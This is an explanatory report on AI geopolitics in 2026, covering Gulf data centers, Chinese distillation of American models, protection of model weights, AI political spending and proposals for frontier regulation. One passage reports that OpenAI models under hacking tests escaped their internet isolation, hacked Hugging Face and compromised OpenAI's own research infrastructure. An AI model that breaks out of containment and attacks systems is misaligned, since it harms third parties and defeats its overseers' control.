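These data centers served shops and banks, and much of the harm from the strikes fell on people trying to pay for things. The American military was also an AWS customer. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the military ran an unclassified version of Claude on AWS. The military did not say whether the strikes affected its work.

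In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. There is no report that Iran has hit Stargate UAE itself.

The threat has changed the plans for the campus. According to Reuters' sources, the remaining 4 gigawatts will probably go to several sites around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, and perhaps caverns in the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. The designs also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and stronger concrete. Work on the first gigawatt continues at the original site with some added protection. G42 said the project was progressing as planned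 and that it kept the details under review.

Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one strike. But each site would need its own power, cooling and guards, and training a single large model is harder when the computers are far apart. Separate sites would therefore suit running finished models better than training new ones.

The American companies have stayed despite the war. None of Stargate UAE's partners has announced that it is leaving. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that Humain was still planning more than 6 gigawatts of its own data center capacity and seeking $2.5 billion from investors.

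### How much control the Gulf has bought

MGX has a financial interest in three competing developers but no known power to make decisions at any of them. If it told Anthropic to delay a model, Anthropic could ignore it and look for money elsewhere. Owning part of all three gives MGX less reason to harm any one of them, though it might hope to learn something from each.

A host government has more leverage. If Abu Dhabi asked OpenAI for an exiled dissident's chat records and OpenAI refused, the government could delay permits for new buildings or cut power to existing ones. With 200 megawatts there, OpenAI could probably leave. With a full gigawatt, it would have to replace one of its largest sites, and some executives might start to wonder whether protecting one man's records was worth losing it.

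Such a threat would also hurt Abu Dhabi. Other American tenants would hesitate to move in, and Washington could stop the next delivery of chips. If Abu Dhabi seized the site, it would have the machines but no right to run OpenAI's models on them, although having soldiers in the building would make it much easier to steal the weights.

So the Emirates could decide what happens on its own land, which gives it some influence over OpenAI but not control. The United States has gained more control over G42 than the Emirates has over OpenAI. G42 gave up Chinese partners to get American chips, and it now has until April 2027 to become an American company or ask permission to keep receiving them without a license.

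## Theft and copying: the pressure on companies' secrets

A foreign government could get an American developer's secrets without seizing a data center, because an employee or a hacker can copy them. A competitor can also learn a lot by asking the developer's model questions. In September, Anthropic (2026) accused seven Chinese developers of questioning Claude for this purpose, mostly through fake accounts.

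### What is worth stealing

| Secret | What a thief could do with it | What the thief would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run or adapt the present model without the developer's safeguards | The know-how to train the next one |
| Training methods and code | Build a similar model with fewer failed experiments | Computers, data and time |
| Chip and data center designs | Build better hardware or run it more cheaply | Factories that can make the chips |
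| Plans and internal messages | Anticipate releases and recruit the right staff | The model itself |

A thief can use a model's weights immediately, but they soon lose value. The best open-weight models are three or four months behind the leading models, so someone who stole a model already on sale would gain a few months at most, though an unreleased model would be worth more.

Training methods keep their value longer than models do, because a trick that saves a tenth of the compute on one training run may do the same on the next. OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft reflected this by giving Microsoft rights to the models for longer than to the methods.

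Stolen weights give a thief some help in building the next model. The thief can query the stolen model without limit, study reasoning that the developer hides from customers, and have the model write code for its successor. This help will grow as models get better at AI research.

### Insiders and intruders

The best documented theft involved hardware secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023 (Help Net Security, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*). He took documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). He told investors there that he could build a world-class supercomputer (ITPro, *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*).

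On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Espionage is the more serious charge because it involves benefiting a foreign government, in this case China's, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. The verdict may deter other engineers, but it came almost three years after Ding finished copying.

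OpenAI's best-known intrusion became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

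Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board saying the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese and other foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denied.

Developers also accuse each other of stealing secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied files about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited people to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI because it said too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but she let xAI file a new version. Such cases are hard to judge because an engineer who changes jobs always takes some know-how along, and California law strongly protects the right to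 change jobs.

AI developers now have to guard their secrets against their own models as well as against spies and disloyal employees. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They hacked Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's account, cited in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026).

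No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public. The nearest precedent is LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on an online forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but by then anyone could download a copy.

### How distillation works

Distillation transfers some of the abilities of a stronger model, the "teacher", to a weaker one, the "student", without access to the teacher's weights. The student's developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad answers, for example by running code the teacher wrote to see if it works. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher did.

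In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, producing 10,750 examples in two languages, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. The team paid for each answer once and could reuse it without limit. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes the project.

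The student learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher writes out the twenty steps it took to solve a difficult equation, instead of giving only the final number, the student can learn a method that helps with other equations. American developers therefore hide or summarize their models' full reasoning, and much of the recent dispute is about attempts to recover it.

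Distillation is legal and common. Frontier developers distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. So the American companies' complaint is about broken contracts and false identities, not the technique.

### The accusations

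Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The September accusations were much larger.

| Developer | Period, or date of accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Accused in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
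| Moonshot | Accused in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Accused in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

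According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic had told members of Congress in June that Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company.

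Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but only Anthropic has the full records. OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, telling a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models by "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026), and Google documented attempts against Gemini.

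Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude in secret, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept copies for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some contained footage of one person from hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic thinks a user linked to the Chinese military uploaded it. DeepSeek's traffic included working passwords for a Russian government database. If the allegations are true, the forwarding also leaked Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company.

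The US government backed the companies in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation (2026). The agencies named six developers, called distillation "the core" of those developers' strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The public version of the advisory has some odd dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also said Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was on sale for only a few days before the June suspension, and K3 came out in July, so Moonshot would have had to work very fast. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, and they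 presumably have classified evidence too. Still, the dates make the advisory less convincing as independent confirmation.

### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, so calling it an attack was a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

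DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when Nature published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some of those models' answers. Their statement doesn't address the 2026 allegations, which concern Claude and later DeepSeek models.

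### How much ability the student gains

Early research suggested that distillation copied style better than substance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the copies hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and problem solving, except on tasks similar to those in the training examples.

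Reasoning proved easier to transfer. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. The training took less than half an hour and raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 27% to 50%.

The difference probably arose because Qwen had already learned most of the mathematics and needed examples of how to apply it step by step. Distillation works best when the student model can almost do the task already. It should therefore help a strong developer like Alibaba much more than a weak one, and it can't replace the data, engineering and compute that made the student strong.

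Anthropic claims that distillation can improve a model broadly. In its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model became more capable in biology and hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not transfer with the abilities. These results are a serious worry if they hold up, though Anthropic has a stake in them.

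A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, conceded that the distilled copies don't match the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions on the Chinese companies, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any of them depends on distillation.

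In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, Anthropic estimated that its new defenses had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. The true reduction may be smaller, because Anthropic can't count exchanges it fails to detect. But Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards.

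That suggests Z.ai was relying quite heavily on American models. But it released GLM-5.4 the same month, based on one of its existing models, so its work had not stopped. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work and a lot of money, though nobody has shown that they would fall far behind without it.

### Washington's response

The government's language has been firmer than its actions. PBS (2026) reported that on 23 April 2026 Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to extract American models' abilities. He promised to share information with developers, work out good defenses with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments.

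The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act a day before Kratsios's memo. The bill would require the government to publish a list of distillers and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. It would also let the president freeze their assets. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

The administration could blacklist companies without a new law. According to Uren, it was preparing in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October it still had not blacklisted any developer for distillation, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

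Uren doubts that sanctions would stop the practice anyway. Chinese students, professors and programmers also want Claude, and gray-market resellers sell it to them for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some can charge so little because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. The June export controls on Fable and Mythos probably did stop distillation of those models, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using them.

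The strongest American measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power completely, according to The Business Times' sources. A shortage of chips also limits what a developer can do with the answers it has collected, because training a student model on them requires computing power.

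### How well the weights are protected

Distillers can copy only some of a model's abilities, but someone who stole the weights would get all of them. Most public discussion of how to prevent such theft uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines the scale's five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop.

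| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's spies on an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's spies on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The levels describe what a defense can withstand, so a company can't reach one just by buying equipment. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024 and thought developers would need the national security agencies' help to reach it.

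The companies' own statements put them around the middle of this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security against criminal groups and most insiders, but it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted it. That degree of protection is close to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could help significantly with cyberattacks and level 4 for those that could automate AI research. OpenAI also tightened its security in 2025, reportedly by limiting which employees could know about a project and keeping more of its technology offline.

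These are statements of intent more than test results, and the models have become much more valuable since. Outsiders can't easily check them because publishing a company's defenses in detail would help attackers. But OpenAI's incident in July 2026 accidentally tested one defense, isolation from the internet, which failed. None of the three leading companies appears to have claimed that it could keep out a state making an all-out effort.

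### What theft does to control

Suppose Quillon AI has an unreleased model nine months ahead of anyone else's, and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. For most purposes, Quillon loses its lead that day. If it finishes a better model six months later, it will be ahead again, because the thief didn't get its staff or methods. But if the stolen model could do most of the work of AI research, the thief could use it to keep up, provided it had enough computers.

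A theft of AGI would create a second holder, probably an intelligence service or a criminal group. The public would have no say over that holder, and the model would have lost its safeguards. This weakens the case for welcoming theft as a check on one company's control. Chinese military researchers have already trained defense systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

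The fear of theft also gives governments a reason to take a role inside the companies. If only the national security agencies can provide level 5 protection, they will want to vet staff, guard buildings and approve who can access the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a voluntary bargain in which a developer tells the government about the models it uses internally and gets better security and access to energy in return. It also notes that companies might merge with a government project or undergo a soft nationalization.

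The public could benefit from this exchange, because officials would know about powerful models that nobody outside the company can see. But a developer that depends on the government for protection would find it harder to refuse the government's other demands. If the Pentagon had controlled access to Claude's weights in February 2026, Amodei's refusal to change the terms of use might have had little effect. Security vetting could also drive out foreign researchers, whom the June export order had already barred from Anthropic's best models.

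Companies can also protect a model by not selling it, since competitors can't learn from answers they never see. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos, which the public can't use. Stix and colleagues expected developers to hold back more of their best systems for competitive reasons, and the risk of distillation makes that more attractive. But then the developer's own staff would be among the few people with access to the most capable AI, so this defense against copying could concentrate power further.

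### Security and self-interest

Warnings about Chinese copying also serve the interests of the American companies that issue them. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and has long supported export controls on chips. In February it argued that people were wrong to take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on abilities extracted from American models. This explanation could be true, but Anthropic would have a reason to believe it even if it were false, because it makes American technology look hard to match and Chinese engineering look less impressive.

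The commerce ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit too. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins, and American developers have been on both sides of it. They trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, usually without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with that history is in a weak position to object when somebody learns from its model's answers, though it has a much stronger case against the use of stolen credit cards and fake identities, which would be wrong whatever the buyer wanted.

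Some defenses could hurt innocent users. The agencies' September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A university running thousands of similar questions for an experiment might look suspicious and unknowingly pay for worse answers. Nobody outside the developer could tell how often this happened.

Security can also be a reason for competitors to cooperate. American developers have shared little information about distillers because they're unsure what antitrust law allows, according to an article in Just Security. The author's organization has asked the government for guidance. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts seems harmless, but if the companies start to agree on which customers to refuse or which models to hold back, it will be harder to tell a joint defense from a cartel.

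## Campaign money and the companies' requests for regulation

In 2026, AI companies, their investors and their staff also tried to influence the government by paying for election campaigns, lobbying officials and publicly asking for laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the largest donors to a campaign for light regulation, and in November he proposed limits on how capable AI should be allowed to become.

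### How a super PAC works

American law limits how much anyone can give directly to a federal candidate. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) collects donations and passes them on to candidates within those limits. Anthropic formed one in April 2026, called AnthroPAC, to which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts, including money from companies, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so it mostly buys its own advertisements. Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts ruled that limits on this kind of independent spending violated free speech.

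Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits that campaign on issues usually don't, and they can pass money to super PACs. Both of the main AI networks include such a nonprofit, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending. So it is easier to find out how much a network spent on a race than where all the money came from.

### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, whose best-known backer is Anthropic, started a few months later to oppose it.

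| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), the Brockmans (at least $25 million together) | Anthropic ($40 million, to the nonprofit) |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
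| Raised, by its own count | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

Most of the donors' figures come from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). The totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and they include the nonprofits' money. Leading the Future's three super PACs had reported raising only $75.8 million by the summer.

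The contest was more complicated than OpenAI against Anthropic, which is how the press often described it. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and Public First says employees of OpenAI and Google have donated to it. Anthropic gave Public First Action two donations of $20 million and barred it from using either to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). But the restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because a nonprofit that can pay for its educational work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

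The networks disagree most about state laws. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides the states'. Public First opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard, and it also supports export controls on AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress hasn't. Companies would find one set of rules cheaper to follow than fifty, but a weak federal law that overrode the states' laws would leave them with fewer duties than they have now. Both networks supported some safeguards, including protection for children online, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

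### The Alex Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first big target. "I appreciate that they're being so direct," Bores said in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

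Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores before the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, probably because it counts allied groups such as Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores and told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

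The primary result does not show whether the AI money had an effect. Bores had more of it behind him than Lasher, who had none, and Bores lost. But Lasher was already the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The effects of the spending could also have canceled out. If the attacks lowered Bores's share of the vote by four percentage points, and the supporting advertisements and the publicity from being attacked raised it by four, the result would be the same as if nobody had spent anything. To measure the effect of money, researchers would need many races with similar candidates and different amounts of spending.

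The race offers some evidence about whether super PACs can intimidate politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs spend partly to signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that regulating AI without the industry's input would bring millions of dollars in attacks, while Public First wanted to show that someone would pay to defend them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, said Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians don't seem to fear it much now. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory".

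Calvin and Carson wanted Bores to win, so they had reason to look for good news in his loss. A legislator elsewhere might also note that Bores lost despite $15 million of help. But Leading the Future failed if it wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of that seat.

### The November elections

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on the Bores race. After that they became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

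On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By Gage's count, Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general-election races, and all of them lost. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

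Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI money, because the candidates it backed did well or badly depending on their party. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked 11 candidates for being too close to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

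A super PAC can also raise its success rate by choosing easy races. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that reported a 92% success rate in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on a safe seat doesn't change who wins, but it may give the donor more access to the winner.

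The networks' campaigns also did not test whether voters agreed with them about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that their advertisements mostly avoided the subject. Voters had clearer views on data centers and opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

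Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and says it is preparing for 2028.

The companies spend much less on lobbying than their backers spend on elections. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent about $24 million. Andreessen alone has given Leading the Future about 14 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying that year. Unlike a super PAC, which can only help choose who votes on a bill, a lobbyist can work on its text.

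### What the companies asked for

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The request was fairly modest because they asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

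Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Competitors might all want to slow down and still not do it. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers and researchers to OpenAI, and someone else would still build the models it was worried about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out what a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, so that people had time to study it first. Amodei doesn't want a general pause.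 He thinks the odds of disaster aren't fixed, and that developers and governments can make the risks very small if they choose well.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. Both said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

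Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers already calculate perplexity during training, so they could start using it quickly.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The model could then become much better at hacking or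 research without getting any closer to the limit.

The bigger difference between the two proposals is who would enforce them. Amodei wants the government to have the power to stop a company. Altman and Brockman's limits would depend, at least at first, on companies agreeing with each other, and a company that stayed out could ignore them.

### The bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although that is what Leading the Future most wants a federal law to do.

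| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

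The MONITOR Act would replace the White House's voluntary review with a legal requirement. The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's proposals, but its liability rule goes beyond them. For example, if a developer's model broke into another company's systems during a test, that company could seek damages from the developer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

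None of these is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democratic majorities to make legislation more likely. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, including many Republicans.

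Another difficulty is that legislation moves more slowly than AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In half that time in 2026, Anthropic went from Mythos, first announced in April, to several stronger models.

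### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to make rules that serve the industry instead of the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

The charge is worth taking seriously, because companies have often asked for rules that mostly hurt their competitors. If every AI developer had to spend $50 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but it could use up everything a new company had raised. A large developer would also get to know the regulators, some of whom would later want jobs there. Anthropic's requests for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation would directly weaken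 its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's best reply is that its strictest proposals would apply to Anthropic itself. It has one of the strongest models, so it would be among the first companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and the government could block its training runs. If the wait delayed each new model by 90 days and competitors abroad didn't have to wait, Anthropic could lose nearly all of its three-month lead over the best open-weight model. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for this.

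Even if Amodei is sincere, the law could end up protecting Anthropic from competition. Congress might keep the expensive paperwork but drop the power to block training. The effect on competition depends mostly on details that politicians have not yet settled.

| Feature | It favors large incumbents if | It binds them if |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests and risk assessments | Every developer has to pay for them | They apply only above a high threshold of compute or revenue |
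| Approval before release | The process is slow and existing models stay on sale | It has fixed deadlines and the regulator is willing to refuse |
| Evaluators inside companies | The companies choose and pay them | The government chooses them and they report to it |
| A wait before a model helps build the next | Smaller developers must wait even when they are behind | Only developers with the strongest models must wait |
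| Limits on ability | The leaders set them and decide who may pass | An independent body sets them and competitors can catch up |
| Liability for harm | Only large companies can afford the insurance | Damages rise with the harm a model does |

Light regulation can serve incumbents too. A national law that replaced the states' rules with very little would suit Leading the Future's donors, who have invested in AI companies. Self-interest is therefore a reason to read both sides' proposals carefully, but it doesn't determine which would be better for the public.

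### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, soon after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition pushes companies to improve their products, so if these companies agreed to slow down, subscribers could pay the same price for a worse chatbot than they would otherwise have had.

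American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers would have to show an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior isn't enough, because companies often reach the same decision separately. The companies can also point out that none of them appears to have slowed down. They have another defense to the extent that they were asking for a law, because courts generally protect competitors who petition the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition.

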